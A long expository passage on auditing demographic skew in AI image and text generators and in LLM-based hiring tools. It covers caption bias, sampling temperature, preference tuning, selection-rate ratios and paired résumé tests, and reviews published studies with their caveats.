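A large number of personas can also give a false impression of variety. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) compares the chip company NVIDIA's set of invented Koreans with official figures for sex, age and province. NVIDIA counts 7 million personas in the set, but it contains one million invented people, each described seven times.

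Running the same model again adds little variety either. Across the ten runs by Amidei and colleagues, the share of women in GPT-4o's output typically varied by only a percentage point or two. Names can be just as repetitive. In the 500,000 stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, about a quarter of all named characters were called Sarah or John.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models describe themselves as members of different demographic groups. The descriptions were systematically more varied for some groups than for others, and the number of words that set them apart from other people's descriptions also differed systematically by group. A persona set could therefore include the right number of people from every group and still make the members of some groups sound much more alike than the members of others.

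### What text and image audits each miss

Text audits can measure traits that a portrait rarely shows, including religion, politics and sexual orientation. They can also follow a relationship through a story, which is how they showed that characters named Maria were so often the ones being tutored. Image audits can do some of this when a scene includes two people, as the emergency scenes did, but not with single portraits. Text audits also reveal when a model avoids gender altogether.

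Image audits measure apparent age and skin colour much better than text audits do, because a story can leave these traits out. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found that models writing in Swedish and English often treat dominant identities as the default. If a story never mentions a character's race, many readers may assume the character is white, but an audit of stated traits will record no race.

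Some products need both a text audit and an image audit. Google's Gemini Storybook writes a ten-page children's story and illustrates it. If the story calls a bear "it" throughout, a text audit will count the bear as gender-neutral, even if a bow tie in every picture suggests that the bear is male.

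## Finding out where a skew comes from

An audit that counts faces can show that one generator mostly draws men and another mostly draws women, but not why. The cause matters for correcting the skew. A developer who adds thousands of photographs of women engineers to the training data may achieve little if the cause is a setting that suppresses whichever group is in the minority.

A skew can begin in the pictures and text that people publish, or in the captions they write. Training, tuning, the way a program picks each output, and the rules and filters that companies add can all contribute to it. These causes leave different traces, but an auditor can see some of these traces only with access to the training data or to the model's weights, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

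### The pictures and text people publish

A model learns to imitate its training data, so the simplest explanation for a skew is that the data has the same one. Balestri cites two studies of online pictures like those image generators learn from. Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) found that gender bias was stronger in images than in the accompanying text on platforms such as Google, Wikipedia and IMDb. Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions in Pixels*, found that pictures for general queries about people clustered around light skin, most often shade 2 on the Monk scale, and around younger ages.

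Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people who searched Google for pictures of occupations ended up with more gender-biased beliefs than those who searched for text descriptions. Online pictures can therefore affect people's beliefs before any model learns from those pictures.

Bailey and colleagues (2022) found that, in web text, words such as "people" appear in contexts more like those of words for men than those of words for women. A language model could pick up a male default from this pattern even if no sentence in its training data said that the typical person is a man.

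But the published record can't explain every default. Given the same four prompts, GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly women. Both companies probably trained on large numbers of web pictures, so either they selected very different ones or a later step pushed at least one model away from the mix of people in its training pictures. Balestri tested only the outputs and could not tell which.

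A developer can test this explanation by changing the mix of people in the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the outputs change to match. This is expensive for a large model but practical for a small one. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained small diffusion models on datasets with a known skew. In one set of faces, at least 95% of the young people were women and at least 95% of the old people were men. Settings that the researchers changed after training could make the outputs more or less skewed than the data.

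### What captions leave out

Captions can skew a model's default person even when the pictures are varied, because captions tend to mention a trait more often when it is unexpected. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) measured this tendency in LAION-5B, the public collection of captioned web pictures used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Across 62 occupations, captions tended to mention women explicitly less often in jobs where more of the people pictured were women.

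A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose women are 20% of the mechanics in the pictures (an invented figure). Captions leave out gender for 32% of these women and 70% of the men, so women's share of the pictures with ungendered captions is:

*(0.20 × 0.32) / (0.20 × 0.32 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.10*

The prompt "a mechanic" resembles a caption that doesn't mention gender. If a model copied its training data perfectly, women would therefore be about 10% of the mechanics it drew for that prompt, half their share of all the mechanics in the training pictures. Even if women were half of the mechanics in those pictures, they would be only 31% of those with ungendered captions.

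The figures for engineers in LAION-5B show the same pattern. Women were 25% of the engineers overall, 40% of those whose captions stated a gender, and 10% of those whose captions didn't.

CLIP seems to have learned a similar skew for gender as well as race. Balestri reports that Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found CLIP more likely to apply the bare word "person" to white and male faces than to others. In related work, they found that image generators guided by CLIP, when given a picture of a Black person and a prompt that names a national identity, can lighten the person's skin.

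CLIP's associations can also affect Stable Diffusion, because the versions that Seshadri and colleagues tested use part of CLIP to convert the prompt into numbers. CLIP's training data is not public, so the researchers could not measure how much of Stable Diffusion's skew came from CLIP.

A developer could separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures by keeping every picture, rewriting the captions to mention gender equally often for men and women, and retraining the model. If the retrained model had a smaller skew, the old captions must have caused the difference. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that rewriting captions to resemble real prompts might help, but they did not retrain a model to test this.

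### How much of the skew is amplification

Caption habits can also make a model look as if it exaggerates its training data when it is mostly copying it. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used CLIP to label gender, then calculated:

*amplification = |% women in the outputs − 50| − |% women in the training pictures − 50|*

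Amplification is positive when the outputs are further from an even split than the training pictures are. Stable Diffusion drew 10% of engineers as women, which is 40 points from an even split. Women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures of engineers, which is 25 points from an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. It is zero if the comparison uses only training pictures with ungendered captions, because 10% of those showed women.

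The researchers repeated this comparison with training captions that were progressively more like the prompts. These are the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
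| Captions worded most like the prompts that don't state gender | 4.35 points |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification comes from the choice of comparison, since the generated pictures were the same throughout. Using captions worded like the prompt matters partly because they describe the same kind of person. Some training captions containing "president" described the head of a local business association or a basketball executive, but the short prompt mostly produced pictures of national leaders.

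Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Many of those captions state the person's gender, and the model's images matched the stated gender 98% of the time, so a low figure was almost guaranteed. Captions that don't state gender are more informative, and amplification for them was still only 2.05 points.

Even with the closest-matching captions, 1.11 points of amplification remain unexplained for the prompt "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The averages also leave out occupations in which the skew changed direction between training and output, so they miss one way a model can depart from its data. These are early models, and the proportions may differ in newer ones.

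This finding changes the diagnosis of the skew more than the harm it does. A user who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten, whether the model exaggerated its data or copied the images whose captions don't mention gender. But a developer who blamed amplification might spend months changing the training algorithm instead of fixing the captions. Developers can avoid that mistake by using training captions as prompts. If the outputs then match the gender balance of the original pictures, most of the apparent amplification comes from the short prompts.

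### Settings that favour the likeliest answer

Many programs favour a model's likeliest outputs, for example by running a language model at a temperature T below 1. If a majority group has probability *p* and there is only one alternative, the temperature changes its share to the following, where the power *k* is 1/T:

*p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)*

For a 61% majority and a power of four, this is 0.138/(0.138 + 0.023), or about 86%.

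| Power | Temperature | Majority's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 97% |
| Only the likeliest answer | 0 | 100% |

Lowering the temperature can turn a minority into a majority, but only if the model is choosing among three or more words. Suppose a model gives John a probability of 42%, and Mary and Anna 29% each. At a temperature of 1, 58% of the characters are women. At a temperature of 0.25, which raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 100%, John's share rises to 69% because the women's total was split between two names.

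Many programs also discard unlikely words. One common method keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a limit such as 95%. If "his" has a probability of 96% and "her" has 4%, the program will never write "her".

Diffusion models have comparable settings. One is *guidance*, which makes the picture follow the prompt more strongly. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

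*guided prediction = prediction with prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)*

In the small models that Roos and colleagues trained, raising the guidance strength *w* increased the skew. The outputs could be less skewed than the training data at low strengths and more skewed at high ones. The researchers attribute this to strong guidance pulling each picture towards the average member of its category, who usually belongs to the majority group.

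They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 steps to remove the noise. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, which means the share of women fell by about three-quarters. The smallest batch contained 673 pictures, enough to rule out chance as the explanation. Because nearly all the lawyers were men at every setting, the number of steps made an existing skew worse but did not create it.

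An auditor can test whether a sampling setting contributes to the skew by changing only that setting and keeping the model and prompt fixed. For a language model, the auditor can also use the temperature formula to calculate how large the change should be. If a character is male in 61% of stories at a temperature of 1 and a single pronoun determines gender, the share should be about 71% at 0.5. If the share is already 99% at a temperature of 1, the sharpening happened before sampling, and raising the temperature to 1 won't undo it.

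### Tuning on people's preferences

After a language model has learned from web text, developers usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns to produce the kind of answer that raters like. Raters who prefer familiar answers could therefore strengthen a default even if they never think about demographics.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference *typicality bias*. They model the score that a rater gives an answer as:

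*score = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the original model)*

This leaves out a small noise term. The number α measures how much the rater favours typical text. Preference tuning tries to raise the score, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best solution to that problem makes an answer's new probability proportional to:

*(original probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β*

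If two answers are equally good, only the first factor separates them. Tuning then has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that the change is part of the model. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.19, γ equals 4, and a 61% majority becomes 86%, as in the table above.

The value of 0.57 comes from real ratings, but the rest of that example is illustrative. *Verbalized Sampling* examines 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one original model and 0.65 using another. These estimates are based on typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they can't be used directly in the formula to predict a real model's skew.

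The raters may also have chosen typical text because it is often clearer, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. The study did not test whether raters prefer stories about a typical kind of person, so applying its findings to demographics is an inference.

Models may lose most of their variety at a stage other than preference tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested saved versions of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its weights from every stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage for two versions of the model, as a percentage of the original model's variety.

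| Stage | Think (reasons before answering) | Instruct (answers directly) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Most of the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning in both versions, before preference tuning began. For the Think version, two other models had written the example answers. If such teacher models usually write about men, a new model could learn the same default, and changing the raters would not remove it.

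The loss of variety came with better answers. In 16 attempts at a story, the original model produced the equivalent of about seven distinct stories, while each finished version produced fewer than three. An automated judge preferred the finished versions' stories more than 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning, not in characters' gender or race, so a demographic audit of the same saved versions would be a useful next step.

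A simple audit would be to give every saved version of a model the same story opening, such as "The surgeon picked up", at a temperature of 1 and compare the probabilities of "his" and "her". A jump in the gap between them at one training stage would show where the skew grew. The prompt should be a story opening because the original model has not yet learned to follow instructions.

Researchers disagree about whether tuning erases variety or only hides it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was switching off the Think model's reasoning. *Verbalized Sampling* reports recovering about two-thirds of the original model's variety in creative writing by asking for several answers with their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without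 probabilities worked about as well, so stating the probabilities may not be what helps.

A varied list also doesn't clearly show a model's defaults. A model asked for five engineers may vary their demographics because people who write lists of examples often do. Three women in a list of five therefore doesn't mean the original model made 60% of its engineers women.

### Drift towards the ideal

The explanations so far concern how common a group is or seems to be, but a model might also favour what it has learned to treat as good. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* that a language model's answers reflect both a statistical norm and an ideal, much as people's use of the word "normal" did in Bear and Knobe's experiments.

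The researchers tested this with an invented hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 the glubbing hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45, along with a grade for each person, and asked it to pick a sample number of hours. Its picks averaged 44.95 when the highest grades went to people near the average, 36.50 when fewer hours earned better grades, and 46.72 when more hours did. GPT-4 reported the average correctly in every version, so misreading the data can't explain the shifts. The theory doesn't explain why the upward shift was much smaller than the downward one.

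Sivaprasad and colleagues then asked GPT-4 for an average, an ideal and an ordinary answer for each of 500 real quantities, such as daily hours of television. For 444 of them, the results were usable and the average and ideal differed. The ordinary answer fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of these, or 68%, compared with the roughly half expected by chance.

This result may have nothing to do with ideals. A few people watch television all day, which pulls the average above the amount that most people watch. A model that gave the most common amount would answer below the average, which is also where the ideal lies. This explanation doesn't apply to the glubbing experiment, because its hours were spread evenly around the average and only the grades changed.

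The study also has some evidence about when the drift appears. The table compares how often the ordinary answer fell on the ideal side of the average in the original and tuned versions of the same Llama models.

| Model | Original | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

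The drift was present before tuning in all but the smallest model, where the result was not statistically significant. Tuning increased it in all five models. The models' ideals may also differ from people's, since the amount and direction of the models' drift across quantities had almost no correlation with the drift in people's answers (−0.02).

All these experiments concern quantities or ratings. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that the same drift underlies gender and other demographic biases, but they did not test this. An auditor could do so by asking for "a typical engineer", "an engineer" and "an ideal engineer", then adapting the study's measure:

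*drift = (share under "typical" − share under the plain prompt) / (share under "typical" − share under "ideal")*

If women are 16% of the typical engineers, 10% of the plain ones and 4% of the ideal ones (invented figures), the drift is 6/12, or 0.5, so the plain prompt's result is halfway between the typical and the ideal. A value near zero would count against this explanation. The measure is unreliable when the typical and ideal shares are close together, because a small sampling error in either can change the result greatly.

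At least one image model's results don't fit the idea that depictions of a typical person drift strongly towards the ideal. Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly women for "a person" but none for "a competent person". If competence is part of the model's ideal, its typical person was far from that ideal on gender.

### What developers add or remove

Companies may also change outputs by filtering the training data, adding instructions that users can't see, rewriting prompts or blocking some finished pictures. Some of these steps aim to make the people shown more varied, but others can create a skew by accident. For example, a filter that removes sexual images may remove more pictures of women than of men.

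Refusals can also skew an audit's results. Balestri reports that earlier audits of ChatGPT-4o found stricter moderation of sexual and female-specific content than of violent or male-specific content. ChatGPT-4o also produced violent pictures of men more readily than comparable pictures of women. If a system blocks more pictures of women than of men, an audit of only the successful requests will overcount men, even if the underlying model draws both equally often.

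Interventions may explain some defaults that run against real-world statistics. Six language models portrayed most American chief executives as women, although women hold about a third of those jobs. Sharpening alone would probably have pushed the share of women below a third. Tuning the models to show more women in senior jobs would explain the result, but so would an unusual set of example stories, and the audit tested neither explanation.

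Auditors can look for an intervention by comparing requests, since it often applies to some and not to others. If a company has corrected how its system depicts a list of occupations, the default demographics may differ sharply between "doctor" and a rarer title such as "phlebotomist". The defaults may also change overnight when the company updates the product. Only the company can confirm the cause, by switching the intervention off and repeating the same prompts.

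### What an outsider can test

An outsider can compare any system's responses to prompts for a typical person, an ideal person, and simply a person, and can change the temperature where the company allows it. For most other causes, an outsider has only weaker substitutes for the tests that use training data or model weights.

| Suspected cause | Check from outside | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
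| Published pictures | Compare the outputs with image search results for the same words | Whether the company trained on similar pictures |
| Captions and short prompts | Add ungendered details, such as a place and an activity | Whether the details themselves suggest a gender |
| Fine-tuning or preference tuning | Ask for a group's share of a job, then ask for individual workers | Whether the model had the same gap before tuning |
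| Company interventions | Compare the app with the API and count refusals | Whether the company changed the training data |

In practice, it can be hard to tell why adding details to a prompt changes the skew. Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". The change could come from the second prompt being more like a real caption, or from the pictures that people associate with offices.

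*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a gap in tuned models between the distributions they describe and the samples they produce. The paper finds this gap in the models' token probabilities and traces it to training that teaches models to follow instructions. Comparing the shares a model states with the individual workers it invents relies on this gap. If a model states that a third of chief executives are women but makes nearly all the ones it invents women, a missing statistic can't explain the skew. But the model may have learned the statistic from government reports and its characters from fiction, so an outsider can't be sure that tuning caused the mismatch.

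### When several causes combine

Several causes can act on the same output, and their effects don't just add up. In the earlier example, women were 20% of the mechanics in the training pictures, and captions reduced this to about 10% for an ungendered prompt. If the program's settings then had the same effect as squaring the probabilities, women's share would fall to about 1%.

Correcting only the captions would raise the figure to 5.9%, correcting only the settings would raise it to about 10%, and correcting both would bring it back to 20%. The captions therefore account for about 5 points if the settings stay as they are, but about 10 points once the settings are corrected. Because no single percentage of the skew can be attributed to the captions, a developer who wants to know how much each cause matters should measure the effect of each correction alone and then of both together.

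## Auditing systems that pick the ideal worker

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software to find the best of the company's job applicants. It gave each applicant between one and five stars, according to Dastin's Reuters story *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The software had learned from CVs sent to the company over ten years. Most of them came from men, as Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) reports, and by 2015 it was clear that the software did not treat men and women alike when it scored applicants for technical jobs.

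Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's college or society, and preferred "masculine" language. Amazon changed the software to treat such terms as neutral but couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in some other way, and gave up on it by early 2017. Bias may not have been the only reason, since the Arab News (2018) version of Dastin's story adds that the software's results were almost random.

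Amazon's software used past applicants as a guide to whom to hire. The word "women's" was presumably rare in their CVs, but that had nothing to do with coding ability. An employer that uses a general language model doesn't rely on data from its own past applicants, but it can't inspect the model's training data either, so it has to test the model's decisions.

### Comparing selection rates

The quickest test uses decisions that a system has already made. The *adverse impact ratio* compares how often the system selects people from two groups:

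*adverse impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group*

If a system sends 30% of men and 21% of women to interview, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.70. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths" guideline treats a ratio of 0.80 or lower as a warning sign, so this system would fail. The guideline compares selection rates, and comparing rejection rates can give a very different result. The same system rejects 70% of men and 79% of women, a ratio of 0.89.

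The ratio also depends on the employer's cut-off. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale from 1 to 5. With a cut-off of 5, women were selected more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants were selected more often than Black and Hispanic ones, and the gender gap almost disappeared. With a cut-off of 3, all the groups were selected at about the same rate. The estimates were imprecise, but an auditor who tried only one cut-off could have reported any of these three results.

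Even a precise ratio can't show that the model caused a gap. The women who applied for these jobs may have been better qualified than the men, in which case a fair model would select them at a higher rate. Equal selection rates can also hide unfair treatment if one group was better qualified.

Small selections can make a fair system look unfair. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Wilson, Kang and colleagues re-examined how the model GritLM ranked equally qualified white and Black men in thousands of simulated selections, each matching a job description with a set of candidates. For each selection, they took the top 50 candidates and divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher. The average ratio was 0.763, and 55% of the selections fell below 0.8.

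A ratio calculated this way can never exceed 1, so chance can only lower it. If a lottery filled 50 places from two large groups of equal size, the ratio would average about 0.81 and would fall below 0.8 in nearly half of the draws. The 55% is only a little above that. It also depends heavily on the cut-off, since only 21% of the selections fell below two-thirds, another cut-off the paper considers. An auditor should keep track of which group is ahead, because a lottery would favour each group about equally often.

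### Running a paired test

A *paired test* submits the same application twice, changing only a demographic signal, so that qualifications don't differ. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), fictitious applicants with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

To run one on a language model, the auditor collects realistic applications, makes two copies of each, and gives the copies names that suggest different groups. The model judges each copy in a separate conversation. The gap then depends only on the pairs in which the two copies get different decisions:

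*gap = (pairs in which only the first group's copy passes − pairs in which only the second group's copy passes) / all pairs*

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs built around real entry-level job advertisements. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs in favour of white names. The name made no difference in 94% of the pairs, but this split is far too uneven to be due to chance.

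A gap in percentage points is hard to judge without the selection rates. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment the gap was about 3.2 points, but so few applicants got a callback that the adverse impact ratio was 0.67. If employers had called back 56% of the Black applicants, the same gap would have given a ratio of 0.95. An auditor should therefore report both rates as well as the gap.

A paired test works only if the names suggest the intended groups to the model, so Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. Names can also spoil the test by suggesting social class, which is hard to separate from race.

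The two groups must also have the same applications. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes a side test that broke this rule. Applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when the researchers reworded the instructions, but the names had ended up on different résumés. With the same résumés, the difference shrank to 0.01.

If the model ranks several candidates at once, the auditor should vary their order. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, which was at least as large as any effect of race or gender they found.

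A third copy of the résumé with no name can reveal effects that a comparison between groups might miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that a model it calls Gemini-fast gave an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether the name was male or female, and whether it was Black, Hispanic or white.

A paired test's biggest weakness is that it measures only the effect of the signal the auditor changes. Swapping first names would not have revealed that Amazon's software penalised the word "women's". For *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Colleges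 differ in prestige as well as race, so this test isolates race less well than one that changes names, but it shows that deleting names may not be enough to prevent bias.

Neither test measures whether the system finds good workers. Software that chose people at random would pass both of them, given enough applicants.

### How ChatGPT imagines and scores applicants

Most hiring audits look at gender or race, but a model may also link gender with age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) traced this link through online pictures, people's beliefs and résumés written by ChatGPT.

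One study started with nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men on all five platforms, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Mistaken guesses about age can't explain the whole gap, because it also appeared among celebrities whose birth dates are public. On IMDb, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men.

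The gap tended to be larger for jobs with higher status and pay, but the pattern was very weak. The correlations were about 0.1, so status and pay each explained only about 1% of the gap's variation across jobs.

The researchers studied text because make-up and photo filters, which might make women look younger in pictures, can't affect it. They measured how closely nine language models associated 3,495 kinds of people with each gender and with youth or old age. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the kinds of people more associated with being male were also more associated with being older, with a correlation of 0.87.

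#### The search experiment

In the next part of the study, 459 Americans used Google Images. One group searched for pictures of people in various jobs, uploaded one picture per job and estimated the average age of people who do that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, and then made the same kind of estimate.

Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed that people in the job were 1.75 years younger than the control group guessed, and those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years older. These figures imply a gap of about 2.4 years, but the paper also reports a gap of 5.46 years from a direct comparison.

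Participants chose their own pictures, so those who already associated a job with young people may have been more likely to choose a woman. Another comparison in the study partly addresses this by accounting for existing beliefs. In the control group, people who thought a job was mostly done by women guessed an average age 2.15 years lower than people who thought it was mostly done by men. Among those who had searched for pictures of jobs, the age gap between female and male pictures was 0.84 years wider. That additional 0.84 years is a more cautious estimate of what the pictures added.

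The control group also gave an ideal age for hiring someone in each job. This age tended to be higher for jobs that people associated with men, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 jobs. Guilbeault and colleagues interpret this as a preference for younger women and older men. But the correlation compares jobs rather than applicants, so it would also appear if people wanted older managers and younger receptionists regardless of sex.

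#### The résumé experiment

The last part of the study tested GPT-4o mini, the model behind a version of ChatGPT, in June 2024. The researchers asked it to write 20 résumés for each combination of 54 jobs and 32 names, or 34,560 in total. The names included Allison Baker and Matthew Owens, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*.

On average, the model made female applicants 1.6 years younger than male applicants, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.92 years less relevant experience. When the prompt gave no name or gender, the applicants' ages and experience fell between those of the named men and women. The women were also younger when the model chose the applicant's gender itself, so the age gap didn't depend on the researchers' list of names.

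GPT-4o mini then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. Comparing only the average scores for men and women would have hidden this reversal.

Guilbeault and colleagues argue that this combination could lead companies to hire women for junior jobs and keep older men at the top. The experiment did not follow anyone's career, so it can't confirm that prediction, but it shows that auditors should test age and gender together.

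The scores are weaker evidence of unfair judgement than they may seem. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* notes that older men scored highest even when their résumés came from the same initial information as women's. But that information was little more than a job title, and the finished résumés differed. A fair judge might well prefer the one with more experience.

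Bias is clearer when the model writes résumés than when it scores them. If someone asks a chatbot to draft a résumé and leaves out dates, the model may invent a shorter career for a woman than for a man. Applicants who supply their own dates avoid that problem, though the model could still score them unfairly. An auditor could measure bias in scoring separately by swapping the names on finished résumés and having the model score them again.

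### Why scoring tests disagree

Published tests disagree about which applicants language models favour. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because three tests of GPT-3.5 found three different patterns. An, Huang, Lin and Tai ran one of these tests with about 361,000 invented résumés whose qualifications were randomly assigned. They summarize the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

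| Test | GPT-3.5's task | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to applicants for entry-level jobs | Men ahead by 1.92 percentage points | White applicants ahead by 2.12 percentage points |
| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | Score invented résumés from 0 to 100 | Women ahead by about 0.45 points | Compared with white men, Black women 0.38 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower |
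| Gaebler and colleagues | Summarize real teaching applications, then rate them from 1 to 5 | Women ahead | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants ahead |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain some of the disagreement. The tests also used different jobs, names and kinds of answer, so it isn't possible to tell which difference mattered most.

Auditors need to test race and gender together. An and colleagues calculated the effect of interviewing everyone who scored at least 80, or about 35% of applicants. Compared with white men, Black women's chances of an interview would rise by 1.7 percentage points and Black men's would fall by 1.4. These effects nearly cancel out when an auditor groups all Black applicants together. They would also easily pass the four-fifths guideline, because the lowest group's interview rate is about 0.92 times the highest group's.

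#### Older and newer models

Gao and colleagues found that the direction of the bias changed after 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model of the 14 that favoured white names. The later models either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points. Of the 12 later models tested for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

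*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) also reports that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was strongest in health care.

One explanation is that developers trained later models to avoid discriminating against women and minorities, and that this training overcorrected. Gao and colleagues suggest this, as does *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues. It is plausible but untested. Researchers could check it by giving the same paired test to versions of one model saved before and after that training. The claim that models changed between generations also needs more evidence, because the panel included only one model from 2023.

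#### Models that match documents

The best-known evidence that AI favours white and male applicants comes from a different kind of system, which ranks résumés but doesn't answer questions or give reasons. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn a document into a list of numbers. Documents with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description.

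Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 real résumés, ranked them against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and looked at the top 10%. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. These percentages count the tests in which the researchers detected a preference, whatever its size. When GritLM ranked résumés for accountants and auditors, for example, the advantage for white names was about 10%.

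The race result depends on how common the names are. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, roughly matching the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used white and Black names that were equally common, the result reversed. Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

The first version is closer to what real applicants would experience, because a typical white American has a more common name than a typical Black American. The second version, which uses equally common names, is better at separating race from familiarity. The preference for white names disappeared in that version, so the main result may largely reflect how often each name appeared in the model's training data, though Black applicants with rarer names would be at a disadvantage whether the cause was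 race or familiarity.

The results for men and women of each race are more informative than the overall figures:

| Groups compared | First group preferred | Second group preferred |
|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% |

Black men did worst here, as they did in the test by An and colleagues, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. However, the table is hard to reconcile with the overall preference for male names. Men had an advantage in 14 of 27 tests when the researchers combined the races, but they had a significant advantage over women of the same race in only nine comparisons, five among white applicants and four among Black applicants. The overall gender figure is therefore weak evidence for a general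 preference for men.

#### The employer and the job advertisement

A model's decisions can also change when the prompt includes more details about the employer. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from people in IT, along with instructions not to discriminate. In a simple test, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no bias. After the researchers added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, all three favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points.

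Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed this gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across all tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, although the gender gaps were generally smaller.

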